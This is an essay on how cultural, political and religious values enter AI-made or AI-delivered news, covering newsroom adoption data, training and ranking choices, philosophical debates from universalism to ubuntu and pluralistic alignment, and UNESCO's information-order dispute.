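# Whose values should AI news systems serve? Cultural, political and religious differences in AI ethics principles for world news

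## Where values enter news made or delivered by AI

An AI news system is any artificial intelligence that people use to gather, write, translate, rank, summarise or answer questions about news. Some of these systems are used in newsrooms, where a journalist checks, or should check, the output. Others, such as ChatGPT or the summaries at the top of Google's results, belong to technology companies and reach readers without an editor's review. Most recent systems run on a large language model, which learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. News audiences disagree about religion, political authority and what the press is for, so any choice of words, order of stories or answer to a question will suit some of them better than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

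### What AI does with news today

Journalists mostly use AI for routine tasks. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, surveyed 1,004 British journalists in late 2024 for *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*. It found that 49% used AI at least monthly for transcription or captions, 33% for translation and 10% for first drafts of articles. Those shares have probably risen since. Newsrooms also use AI to share stories with each other. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation, or CNTI (2025), describes an exchange in which ten broadcasters in nine European countries share stories through AI transcription and translation. The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* describes a much larger role for AI at five outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy, where AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks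 with little supervision) help to report, edit and publish.

Newspapers seldom disclose their use of AI, so it is harder to say how much of the published news AI writes. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,000 articles from about 1,500 American newspapers through an automated detector, which flagged roughly 9% as partly or wholly AI-written. The detector flagged 27.7% of weather stories but only 5.3% of those on religion and 4.3% of those on conflict and war, so newspapers seem to use AI least on topics where readers' values clash most. It also flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish, so minority-language readers in the sample get a larger share of their news from AI.

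Only a minority of people deliberately get news from chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents worldwide did so weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called chatbots their main source of news. Much of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, along with southern and eastern Europe. Far more people see AI answers without looking for them. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 57% of respondents saw or used AI answers or summaries in search in the past week, and Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of American adults see them at least sometimes. Neither figure is limited to news, and Google turns its summaries off for some searches about breaking news. The weekly audience for AI answers about public affairs is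 therefore probably well above 10% and below 57%. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) lists the nine countries in Simon's survey as Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, none of which is in Africa or the Middle East.

A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, according to the Reuters Institute, and this use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak. Convenience is the main draw. In Simon's survey, 64% of respondents gave faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, while only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. They have some reason for caution. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they run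 into inaccurate information at least sometimes. Yet fewer than half of users say they regularly click through to the original article, so the rest mostly see only the chatbot's version.

### From reporter to reader

In an invented but ordinary case, a court in Lahore convicts a man of blasphemy over a Facebook post. A reporter for an international news agency covers the hearing in Urdu, the agency publishes in English, a news app carries the story, and a reader in Jakarta asks a chatbot whether the verdict was fair. Six decisions shape what that reader gets: the editor's rules, the choice of training text, post-training, the operator's instructions, the ranking goal and local law. Different people make these decisions, and most of them have never heard of the case.

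The editor's rules apply first. They determine whether the reporter may put the recording through an AI tool, whether a person must check the translation, and whether the article repeats the offending words. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, compared Reuters, the BBC and The Guardian and found that each uses AI according to its funding and editorial values. But Russell and colleagues looked for a public AI policy at 200 American outlets and found none at 186. In Britain, 60% of journalists in the Reuters Institute survey said that their main outlet had some AI rules, but only 27% knew of any on bias and fairness. And 57% said that their outlet relied entirely on AI tools from outside suppliers, so someone else has already made the next two decisions for those newsrooms.

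The first of these is the choice of training text. In pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model, the system processes a huge amount of writing, predicting each next word (or piece of a word) and adjusting its internal numbers to make the right one more likely next time. The model can pick up values from this text even if developers don't intend it to. Those values depend on which languages, websites and newspapers the developers collect, including how much state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, funds or controls closely enough to shape what they publish. In the Lahore story, this could affect the word used for the offence. Urdu reports call it *tauheen-e-risalat*, roughly "insult to prophethood". English-language journalism says "blasphemy", a word with a long Christian history, and a model trained mostly on English will very likely use it too. The model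 may also drop the blessing that Pakistani newspapers put after the Prophet's name, which an editor in London would consider neutral style but a reader in Lahore might find disrespectful.

A model that has only been pretrained can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers shape how it answers in a later stage called post-training. They usually first give the model example questions with good answers to imitate, then show it pairs of answers, one marked as better, and adjust it towards the better one. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' stances change during post-training. They put 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion to small open models at intervals, and had another model classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When they trained one model on real conversations between people and an earlier chatbot,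 the probability of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the rise in the first tenth of the training. When they trained the same starting model on a machine-written set of everyday tasks instead, it barely moved towards neutrality and gave more answers in favour of immigration. Further training on popular datasets of paired answers did little to change these stances, because the better and worse answers mostly expressed the same values.

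So a choice of dataset that looks technical can decide a political stance. It can also exaggerate one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which two groups, for instance Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which the first group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. If a trained model's answers match the first group on *n*₁ questions and the second on *n*₂, its agreement score is

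$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A model that mirrored its training set would score 0.7 when the first group supplied 70% of the examples. On the questions that the training covered, the models' answers favored the majority view more than the data did. The effect shrank when the models reasoned before answering. Later correction was unreliable, since some methods left an existing tilt nearly intact even with perfectly balanced data. The tilt also passed to smaller models that learned from the first one's output on tasks with no opinion questions, which should worry a newsroom that buys a cheap model without knowing which model it learned from. The main experiments used only American opinions and models of seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the popular chatbots. The paper does not test whether the same holds for, say, Pakistani and French views of blasphemy, though nothing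 in the mechanism is specific to American parties.

The model also has standing instructions before the reader in Jakarta types a question. The operator, the company that puts the model into a product, writes these instructions, and the user normally never sees them. Developers limit what operators can ask for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* explains that OpenAI's own rules override everything, businesses that build on its models can customise behaviour within those rules, and users can adjust what remains. On politically or culturally sensitive questions, OpenAI wants thoughtful answers "without promoting any particular agenda", and its specification adds that refusing to discuss a topic is also a kind of agenda. Many people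 would accept this approach, but a devout reader may believe that some questions about the Prophet should not get a balanced discussion, and for that reader an even-handed answer takes a side.

An instruction can also change a chatbot's politics overnight, without any retraining. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that on 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about other things. The company blamed a change to the instructions which, in its words quoted by IT-Online, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It said the change broke its internal policies and promised to publish its instructions from then on. An operator acting within policy can make the same kind of change, and this is one of the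 cheaper ways to build a chatbot for a single country.

The ranking goal determines whether the reader in Jakarta sees the Lahore story. A news app or search engine gives each item a score and puts the highest scores on top. The score is typically a prediction of how likely this reader is to click, stay or subscribe, and somebody chose what it predicts. An app designed to maximise clicks may rank the angriest version of the story first, while one designed to avoid offence may rank the verdict so low that the reader never sees it. Ranking by public importance requires a person to define importance. With personalisation, two readers in the same city can get different front pages from the same goal.

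Local law applies at the last stage, when news reaches the reader, but it can also affect every earlier stage. Pakistan's telecoms regulator blocked Wikipedia for a few days in February 2023 over material it considered sacrilegious. A company that wants to keep operating in a country has a strong reason to adjust its product before the regulator acts. Readers cannot easily tell whether the result reflects a legal requirement, an editorial judgment or a flaw in the model.

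### What a charter is

People who want to guide these decisions often write a charter, a published set of principles that signatories adopt voluntarily and no court enforces. Press-freedom groups, journalists' unions, United Nations bodies, religious institutions and media companies have all produced them. The best known on AI in journalism, the Paris Charter of 2023, addresses news media everywhere. But a charter commits only its signatories, so broadcasters and AI companies that decline to sign owe nothing under it. A broadcaster that signs can turn the text into staff rules and discipline people who break them, but that power comes from the employment contract.

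Other documents have more force. A developer's specification affects every user of the model, because the developer trains the model to follow it. A statute binds everyone within its territory. Of the six decisions in the Lahore story, a charter for news organisations directly covers the editor's rules and, if the outlet runs its own ranking, the ranking goal. It can call for changes to AI companies' training text, post-training and instructions, but it cannot enforce them. Even inside newsrooms, keeping the promise takes work. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, 20 media managers describe how they are rebuilding their workflows as human oversight, a common element of such principles, comes under pressure.

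### Three kinds of disagreement

Arguments about whose values an AI news system should serve tend to run together three disputes that have different parties and different stakes.

One difference is political and concerns democracy and the standing of rulers. In December 2016 the BBC's Thai-language service published a profile of Thailand's new king, which the BBC regarded as routine coverage of a head of state. Thai law punishes insults to the monarch with up to fifteen years in prison, and in August 2017 a court sentenced a student activist, Jatupat Boonpattararaksa, to two and a half years for sharing the article on Facebook. A chatbot that summarises the profile for a user in Bangkok repeats material that he was jailed for sharing. In such disputes one party often writes the law, so "respect local values" can mean respect for whoever governs.

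Religious disagreement concerns blasphemy and sacred persons, and need not involve a government. The Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten printed twelve cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in September 2005. Several European papers reprinted them during the protests that followed, while most large British and American papers described them in words. Editors who shared a commitment to press freedom disagreed about whether readers needed to see the pictures. The same choice arises each time someone looks up the affair and gets an AI search summary that can include images, and some of the people searching regard the pictures as a grave offence.

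Journalists also disagree about what their work is for. Some put neutrality and scrutiny first, others social harmony or national development. These aims conflicted in Kenya's election of March 2013. More than a thousand people had died in the violence after the previous vote, and many Kenyan newsrooms, afraid of setting it off again, played down the failure of electronic voting equipment and the doubts about the count. Critics, including Kenyan journalists, said the press had abandoned its job to preserve calm. Both sides wanted a peaceful democracy, and their disagreement was not religious. An AI system that ranks election-night reports needs a rule for unproven claims of fraud, and a rule that satisfies one side will seem reckless or timid to the other.

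Real cases mix cultural, political and religious disputes. Some Thais revere their king almost religiously, and a government can present censorship as a way to preserve harmony. It still helps to ask which kind of dispute is involved, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A warning before an image might satisfy many readers in the cartoon case, but it would not have helped Jatupat.

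Which values should govern AI news systems is a separate question from who may choose them. A person can believe that a free press is right for every society and still deny that a company in California or a campaign group in Paris has legitimate authority to decide the matter for Lahore. A national regulator may have that authority and still choose badly. The charge of imposition gets its force from the question of who decides, because to impose a principle is to apply it to people who had no fair part in making it and no real way to refuse it. Newsrooms can decline to sign a charter, but their readers and almost everyone who uses a chatbot never get that choice.

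## Philosophical positions on whose values should govern

A charter meant to represent journalists everywhere depends on one of two claims. Either some moral principles hold in every society, or people who disagree about morality can still agree on rules for the press. Philosophers and media ethicists have defended both claims, mostly without AI in mind. Their arguments also apply to AI news systems because they concern what a news organisation owes to people who do not share its outlook.

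### Universal principles

Universalism is the view that some moral principles hold for every society, whatever its members believe. Its best-known defender in media ethics, the American scholar Clifford Christians, concedes in *The Problem of Universals in Communication Ethics* that the eighteenth-century project of deriving morality from reason alone has failed, and starts instead from what human beings are. He uses an example from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Parents owe a newborn child care whether or not they agreed to it, so at least one duty exists that no contract created. Christians adds that people become persons only by communicating with others, so nobody can treat others as worthless without denying part of their own humanity. He concludes that human life is sacred regardless of merit, class or ethnicity. He calls this a proto-norm, a commitment that underlies the rules of particular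 cultures and that each culture expresses in its own way.

Truth-telling, human dignity and non-violence are supposed to follow from it. Christians and Michael Traber, a Swiss missionary and journalist, edited a 1997 collection whose contributors looked for shared norms in Arab-Islamic, African and other traditions. Christians's later article *Non-violence in Philosophical and Religious Ethics* describes non-violence as the least developed of the three principles in media ethics. *New digital technology and global communication ethics*, published by the Christian communication charity WACC, gives all three priority online because they are as global in scope as the internet.

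Critics point out that people who believed they held a universal truth ran the Inquisition and the Gulag. Christians replies that the sacredness of life is a commitment open to revision, and that it does not entitle anyone to convert or control dissenters. Moreover, without some universal norm, the powerful could claim to speak for everyone. This is a fair answer to the charge of oppression, but it does not settle who may interpret the norm, and most disputes about news are about interpretation.

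In *Cultural Pluralism and Media Ethics*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, doubts that reverence for human life is a universal norm. Metz argues that many Buddhists see no sharp difference between the value of human and animal lives, that utilitarians care about how well lives go, and that Confucians who speak of dignity usually attach it to the capacity for virtue. Even if the norm were universal, journalists could not use it to decide whether to serve voters or rulers, because a democracy and a benevolent autocracy might keep equally many people alive. Truth is not much more help, since editors cannot publish every truth and need some reason to choose.

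Christians could answer that local cultures are meant to supply the detail, but this leaves those cultures to settle the hard cases. In the invented Lahore blasphemy case, the prosecutor can appeal to the dignity of believers and the defence to the dignity of the accused. The norm is still useful because it clearly rules out an article that encourages a mob to kill the man.

In *Global Media Ethics*, Stephen Ward, a Canadian media ethicist, asks journalists to act as agents of a global public sphere, put the world's citizens before their own country, and frame issues from more than one national perspective. Objectivity then means avoiding bias towards one's own nation as well as between groups inside it. His position does not depend on a norm that everyone already holds. Ward criticises news organisations that gave up impartial reporting once the Iraq War began in 2003, so the principle can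 also be used to criticise powerful Western newsrooms.

On this view, principles are sound if the interested parties could construct and agree on them through fair deliberation. *Philosophical Foundations for Global Journalism Ethics* (2005), also by Ward, uses a method of this kind to defend three principles, which it calls the claims of credibility, justifiable consequence and humanity. Ward considers universal consent too strong a demand and suggests that agreement among most major journalism associations and news organisations might be enough. That would leave out readers, small newsrooms and the companies that make chatbots.

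Another worry is whose philosophy this ideal reflects. Times Higher Education's *Global Journalism Ethics*, a review of Ward's book, traces the ideal to Stoicism, Roman civic law, Christian humanism and Kant. The Conversation's *Global journalism needs global ethics* acknowledges postcolonial unease about "global values" and replies that Ward builds on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. The Declaration is a broader base than Kant, though many of today's states did not exist in 1948 and had no vote on it.

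### Relativism and the demand for tolerance

Relativism is the view that moral principles are valid only relative to a society or tradition. It appeals to people who dislike rich countries lecturing poor ones, and it seems to give AI developers the simple rule of adopting the values of the country where the reader lives.

Metz gives two reasons to reject moral relativism. First, if majority belief makes something right, a majority can never be mistaken. Most Americans in the nineteenth century thought interracial marriage immoral, and a relativist has to say that it was immoral for them. Second, relativists seem to exempt relativism from their own rule, since they want everyone to accept it whatever their society believes. Metz grants that neither argument is conclusive. A careful relativist can answer the second by saying that relativism describes what morality is and isn't a moral rule.

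The demand for tolerance is itself a moral rule, so relativism applies to it too. The British philosopher Bernard Williams set out the problem in *Morality* (1972). Relativists start from the claim that "right" only ever means "right for a given society", and conclude that outsiders ought not to interfere with other societies. But that "ought" is meant to bind all outsiders, whatever their own societies believe, and the starting claim allows no such "ought". If Californian culture prizes the worldwide spread of free speech, a Californian company that pushes free speech on Lahore acts rightly by the only standard that applies to it under relativism. Anyone who objects needs at least one principle that binds both places, for instance that people should have a say in the rules they live under.

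Many societies do value tolerance, as a relativist may reply, but a rule of tolerance then restrains only the societies that already accept it, which were never the main worry. The simple rule for developers also assumes that each reader belongs to one society. A Christian in Lahore belongs to a city, a nation and a church, and these may well disagree about blasphemy law.

### Ubuntu and other communitarian accounts

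Communitarians think that media ethics goes wrong when it starts from separate individuals and their rights. Christians, who is also a universalist, is one of them. In the article on non-violence, Christians criticizes the social contract tradition, in which morality rests on an agreement among individuals, for imagining people as Robinson Crusoes who owe each other nothing until they agree to it. Christians argues instead that the self forms through dialogue.

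The most discussed African version draws on ubuntu, a word for humanness in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, and on the saying that a person is a person through other persons. *African Ethics and Journalism Ethics* (Metz, 2015) turns the saying into a moral theory. In this theory, people become "real" persons, meaning morally good ones, by living in community. Community combines identity with solidarity. Identity means thinking of oneself as part of a "we" and cooperating freely and openly, and solidarity means caring how other people's lives go and acting to help them. Together these amount to friendliness in a broad sense, and deceiving or exploiting people is wrong because it is very unfriendly.

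Metz argues that innocent people deserve friendly treatment. He allows unfriendliness towards wrongdoers only as far as it is needed to counteract what they did, and never beyond the scale of the wrong. An editor could apply this test to a story exposing a corrupt official. Harsh coverage of the bribe passes if it helps to stop or repair the harm, but details of the official's marriage probably don't. Metz denies that the theory is relativist, because "community" means a specific kind of relationship, not whatever a group approves. He also denies that it puts the group before the individual, because it values each person for their capacity to form such relationships.

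Oyowe (2013), then a lecturer at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argues that Metz's theory cannot both put harmony first and protect individual freedom. The original theory located value in harmonious relationships. To stop people from sacrificing individuals for harmony, Metz grounded human dignity in each person's capacity for community, which even a prisoner in solitary confinement has. But Metz also says that community is valuable partly because people join it freely. The theory then seems to rest mainly on freedom and looks like liberalism in communal language. If harmony does come first, it is hard to see how the theory protects a gay person whose neighbours regard homosexuality as a threat to harmony. Metz answers that the capacities for free choice and for community are different, since many free choices have nothing to do with community. Oyowe accepts the difference but says the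 dispute is about which capacity gives people dignity.

For news, I would-be defenders of ubuntu can live with this objection.

If Oyowe is right, Metz's version still protects reporters and dissenters, but for much the same reasons as liberalism does, so it no longer counts as a separate foundation. The more collectivist versions, by contrast, could justify dropping a story about a gay rights march for the sake of harmony.

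South African scholars have had other doubts. Fourie (2008), in *Ubuntuism as a framework for South African media practice and performance*, questions whether ubuntu can serve as a media theory and prefers to build on diversity and pluralism. *Ubuntu Journalism and Nation-Building Magic* (2016) grants that ubuntu helps to build a nation but argues that journalists who invoke it also promote a "magical" idea of nationhood. Herman Wasserman, a South African media scholar, draws on colonial history to argue that a word such as "dignity" gets its meaning from local experience. In 2000, for example, South Africa's Human Rights Commission summoned editors to hearings on racism in the media. Some saw the hearings as a defence of black South Africans' dignity and others as a threat to press freedom, a disagreement that simply listing "dignity" in a charter would not have settled.

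### Agreement for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that people who will never share a religion or philosophy can still live under common principles through an overlapping consensus, in which they agree on the same principles for different religious or moral reasons. One example is the rule that a news report must not present an accusation as proven. A Muslim jurist can accept it because the Qur'an tells believers to verify reports, a Confucian because a trustworthy person does not speak carelessly, and a secular lawyer because the accused deserves a fair trial. Rawls distinguished such a consensus from a truce, which each side keeps only until it becomes strong enough to break it.

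Critics object that Rawls gets agreement by counting only "reasonable" views, roughly those whose holders already accept other people as free and equal. But Rawls never claimed to persuade everyone, and someone who would force a creed on others has little ground to complain of being excluded. The theory still offers charter writers less than they might hope. *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which extends it to relations between countries, gives only a short list of universal human rights, with no right to democratic government and no full right to free expression.

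Michael Walzer, another American philosopher, separates "thick" morality, the detailed values of a particular society, from a "thin" morality that people recognise across borders. *Thick and Thin* (1994) opens with marchers in Prague in 1989 who carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer understood at once, from abroad, that they wanted leaders who did not lie and newspapers they could believe, though their ideas about a just health service might have differed from his. He accepts that thin morality is too sparse to run a newsroom, but it lets outsiders object to plain lies and brutality without designing another society's institutions.

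Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought several of these ideas to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that developers should look for a fair way to choose principles instead of searching for the true moral theory. Even if they found the true theory, they could not persuade everyone of it by evidence and reason, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who disagree. Gabriel considers three ways to choose principles fairly.

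One option Gabriel considers is a worldwide overlapping consensus on values. Human rights are its most likely content, since writers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all defended them. Rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance, while rights to particular goods give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also looked at the many published codes of AI ethics and found that shared words such as "fairness" may hide disagreement about their meaning. He judged talk of a consensus premature.

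Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might be the accused man in Lahore, an offended believer or the reporter would probably want an accurate account of the charge and the defence, and perhaps a warning before any offensive material. A devout critic can object that setting faith aside, even in imagination, already gives up the most important consideration.

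The last is social choice, which combines individual views by voting or some other rule. It runs into an old mathematical problem. Suppose three equally large groups rank three ways of covering the Danish cartoons, which are to show them, describe them or leave them out:

- Group 1 prefers show, then describe, then leave out.
- Group 2 prefers describe, then leave out, then show.
- Group 3 prefers leave out, then show, then describe.

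Two of the three groups prefer showing to describing, two prefer describing to leaving out, and two prefer leaving out to showing. Every option loses to another, so following the majority's preferences doesn't settle which to choose. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for ranking three or more options can avoid all such problems while meeting a few mild conditions. Voting can still produce a decision, but the decision may depend on the voting rule or the order of votes.

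Metz tries to build a consensus for the media at a level between deep beliefs and detailed rules. Many Islamic and Confucian thinkers, as Metz reads them, believe that those with the best education and character should rule. Such rulers can still make mistakes, and they need to hear about them if they want to improve people's lives. This theory therefore gives them a reason to permit an independent press, though many governments that invoke Islamic unity or Confucian harmony do the opposite. Metz claims only that adherents of these traditions could sensibly accept this argument, not that they do. That is a weakness if a charter needs actual consent, but critics of censorship can still use the argument to appeal to the censor's own principles.

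Metz argues that even if the law should allow blasphemous cartoons, a newspaper acts wrongly when it publishes them to a wide audience as a gratuitous insult, and that the wider the expected reach, the stronger the reason against publishing. This rule is hard to apply to AI search. A single system reaches hundreds of millions of people, which favours caution, but each of them asked a question, so the answer is more like a page that people must seek out.

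### When a principle becomes an imposition

Where an idea began has no bearing on whether it is true. The common argument that press freedom does not apply outside the West because it is a Western idea is therefore invalid. The history is also more mixed than the argument assumes. Anders Chydenius, who led the campaign for Sweden's press freedom law of 1766, published a translated account that praised imperial China for letting subjects criticise the emperor.

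Suppose a committee of European journalists wrote a faultless charter, and it came to govern newsrooms in Lagos without anyone there having a say. Nigerian journalists would have a grievance even if they agreed with every line, just as a court wrongs a guilty man if it convicts him without hearing him. Exclusion also makes mistakes more likely, since the people left out are often the ones who know how a rule will work in their language or under their laws.

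Both marks of imposition, exclusion from the drafting and the lack of a real way to refuse, come in degrees. A large broadcaster can decline to sign a charter with little consequence, while a small newsroom whose foreign donor makes signing a condition of funding is formally free to refuse but would lose the money. Some users who dislike a chatbot's rules can switch to a competitor, but not those whose government blocks every chatbot except an approved one. Adapting a system to a country can therefore impose values just as exporting one can.

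A workable test of whether a rule is imposed on people is whether they can challenge and change it once it exists. Requiring that they helped draft it would make almost every rule an imposition, since hardly anyone helps draft the rules they live under. Imposition can also be justified. It would be right to ban AI systems from inventing evidence against an accused person, even if a ministry that wanted the evidence invented objected. Gabriel similarly argues that oppressive practices may call for limits on technology even where those practices have wide local support, and denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how people there use AI. Whoever imposes a rule must justify it, which can be easier when the rule prevents serious harm to a third party than when it reflects a preference for one style of journalism.

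### Who speaks for a culture

In the early 1990s several Asian leaders, most prominently Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew and Malaysia's Mahathir Mohamad, argued that "Asian values" put order, family and the community ahead of individual liberty. In 1993 Asian governments met in Bangkok before a world conference on human rights and declared that human rights are universal, but that countries should consider them in the light of regional, historical and religious differences. Days earlier, more than a hundred Asian non-governmental organisations had met in the same city and declared that culture does not excuse violations of those rights.

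The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen answered the governments in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). Sen observed that about 60% of the world's people live in Asia, and that no set of values unites them and separates them from everyone else. The emperor Ashoka called for tolerance between sects in the third century BC, and Confucius advised telling a ruler the truth even if it gave offence. Europe also has plenty of authoritarian thinkers. Sen further argued that the poor have a stake in press freedom. No substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, he argued, because such governments cannot easily ignore hunger.

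Sen needed to show only that the traditions contain internal disagreement, and a few good examples are enough for that, even if he picked the liberal-sounding passages out of traditions that were mostly not liberal. Such disagreement also counts against some of Metz's generalisations, including the claim that Confucians generally reject democracy. South Korea and Taiwan both have a strong Confucian heritage and competitive elections. Metz does record disagreement elsewhere. Nearly all Muslims regard blasphemy as wrong, but some hold that punishing it is for God, not a human court.

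A developer who wants an AI news system to respect "Pakistani values" has to choose whose account of those values to use. Pakistan's constitution declares that Ahmadis, who consider themselves Muslims, are not Muslims. A chatbot that repeats this as fact adopts the state's definition over the Ahmadis' own. The question of who decides also applies to regional ideas such as the "local universal" of ICESCO, the Islamic world's educational and cultural organisation. Surveys can show how many people hold each view, but the majority's view does not represent those who disagree with it.

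### Three meanings of a pluralistic model

Value pluralism is the view that there are several real values, which can conflict and cannot all be ranked on one scale. Isaiah Berlin, the British philosopher most associated with it, insisted that it is not relativism. A value pluralist can think that freedom of speech and reverence for the sacred both have real worth, for everyone, and that choosing between them loses something. Critics complain that this leaves no way to decide, but some comparisons remain possible. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, borrow one from economics. If *o*₁ to *o*ₙ score a model on separate values, model *M*₁ is a Pareto improvement on *M*₂ when

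$$o_i(M_1)\ge o_i(M_2)\ \text{for every } i \quad\text{and}\quad o_j(M_1)>o_j(M_2)\ \text{for some } j$$

If one translation model is more accurate than another and no less respectful, it is better, however much weight we give each quality. But if one model is more accurate and the other more respectful, someone has to decide how to weigh accuracy against respect before giving each model a single overall score.

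The same paper gives three definitions of a pluralistic model:

- An **Overton-pluralistic** model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population would agree with it.
- A **steerably pluralistic** model, given a viewpoint such as a religion or a school of thought, answers in a way that faithfully reflects it.
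- A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of the population would give an answer, so does the model, 30% of the time.

Presenting a range of reasonable views produces false balance if the range is badly drawn, steering a model toward a group's values can reduce the group to a stereotype, and matching a population's views requires someone to choose the population. Developers still pursue all three approaches. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural adaptation as a popular use of steering. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system used a group of community-specific models and another model to merge their answers. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the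 Machine*, wants evaluators to describe the spread of values in a model's answers rather than prescribe the right ones. This helps show whose values a system expresses, but a developer still has to choose what the system should do.

The Lahore verdict shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose the court sentenced the man to seven years, he says someone else used his account, and his lawyer has appealed. Readers in three imaginary countries ask an AI news system to summarize the trial and say whether the verdict was fair. The survey figures below are invented.

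| View of the verdict (invented figures) | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court was right to punish him | 70% | 40% | 5% |
| Such a post is wrong, but punishing it is for God | 20% | 45% | 25% |
| People have a right to publish such posts | 10% | 15% | 70% |

If the Overton-pluralistic model includes any view with at least 10% support in the reader's country, and the steered model adopts the view of the country's largest group, the summaries differ like this:

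| Definition | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all three views | Gives all three views | Leaves out support for the punishment |
| Steered | The court defended what believers hold sacred | The post was wrong, but the court had no business punishing it | The court jailed a man for exercising a right |
| Distributional | 70% of answers approve of the verdict | 40% approve | 5% approve |

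The Overton summary in Country C omits the view that best explains why the verdict happened. Raising the threshold to 15% would not restore that view, and would remove the free-speech view from the summary in Country A, where few people hold it. Averaged across the three countries, the views have about 38%, 30% and 32% support, so a summary based on the average would include all of them. For international news, an Overton window based on several countries therefore seems better than a national one, especially if the summary also reports each view's level of support in each country.

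Steering serves readers well if they choose the viewpoint themselves and know they have chosen it. If the operator sets it by country, three in ten readers in Country A get a view they reject. The distributional model gives each reader one opinion, roughly at random, without telling them that their neighbour got another. The gap between two populations is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares holding each view. For A and C, this is (65 + 5 + 60) / 2, or 65 percentage points, so a model matched to A would be badly wrong for C. Matching is much better suited to answering what people in Country A think than whether the verdict was fair.

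The charge, the conviction, the sentence, the man's denial and the appeal must stay the same in all nine summaries. A summary may leave out the offending words, or use a respectful title for the Prophet, but readers should be told if something has been left out. Sorensen and colleagues' definitions need a correction before anyone uses them for news, because they count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. The second test is dangerous in a criminal case. If 80% of people in Country A believed that the man wrote the post, four in five readers would get an answer from a distributional model stating that he did, while his appeal was still pending.

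## UNESCO's dispute over world news principles, 1970s to 1990s

Governments and journalists have tried before to agree on principles for world news. They tried at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, where every member state has one vote. By the 1970s developing countries held most of those votes. Many were former colonies that objected to seeing themselves through Western reporting. The dispute lasted about fifteen years, and the United States and Britain left UNESCO before it ended.

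### The complaint about news agencies

Four Western agencies dominated international news at the time: Associated Press and United Press International in the United States, Reuters in Britain and Agence France-Presse in France. A Nairobi newspaper that wanted a story about Lagos would often have to buy it from an agency in London or Paris. In *Revisiting 45 years of history in communication policies*, by Nordenstreng and Somavia, the Chilean diplomat Juan Somavia recalls that developing countries felt the agencies described them with a cultural and often political bias, even to their own citizens.

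In July 1976 ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that formally belonged to neither Cold War bloc, argued in New Delhi that a few people decided what the world should know because a few countries owned the means of sending news. In their declaration, quoted in *The New World Information and Communication Order* (Nordenstreng, 2019), they said that everyone else had to see each other, "and even themselves", through the news agencies, and that freedom of information therefore meant the freedom of those few to spread what they liked. A month later a summit of the movement's 87 members called for a new international order in information to match the new economic order they were already demanding. The demand became known as the New World Information and Communication Order.

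The ministers had a point, since a legal right to publish is of little use to people who have no printing press, transmitter or reporters abroad. Their proposed remedies were more divisive. In 1978 Mustapha Masmoudi, Tunisia's delegate to UNESCO, collected the demands in one paper. George Dalley, an American official, summarised it for Congress in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *UNESCO and Freedom of Information* (1979). By his account, Masmoudi wanted more aid, fairer access to communication resources and a right of reply to inaccurate stories, but also a right for states to restrict information crossing their borders and an international tribunal to monitor the media. Dalley was an opponent, though he also told Congress that some of the complaints were true.

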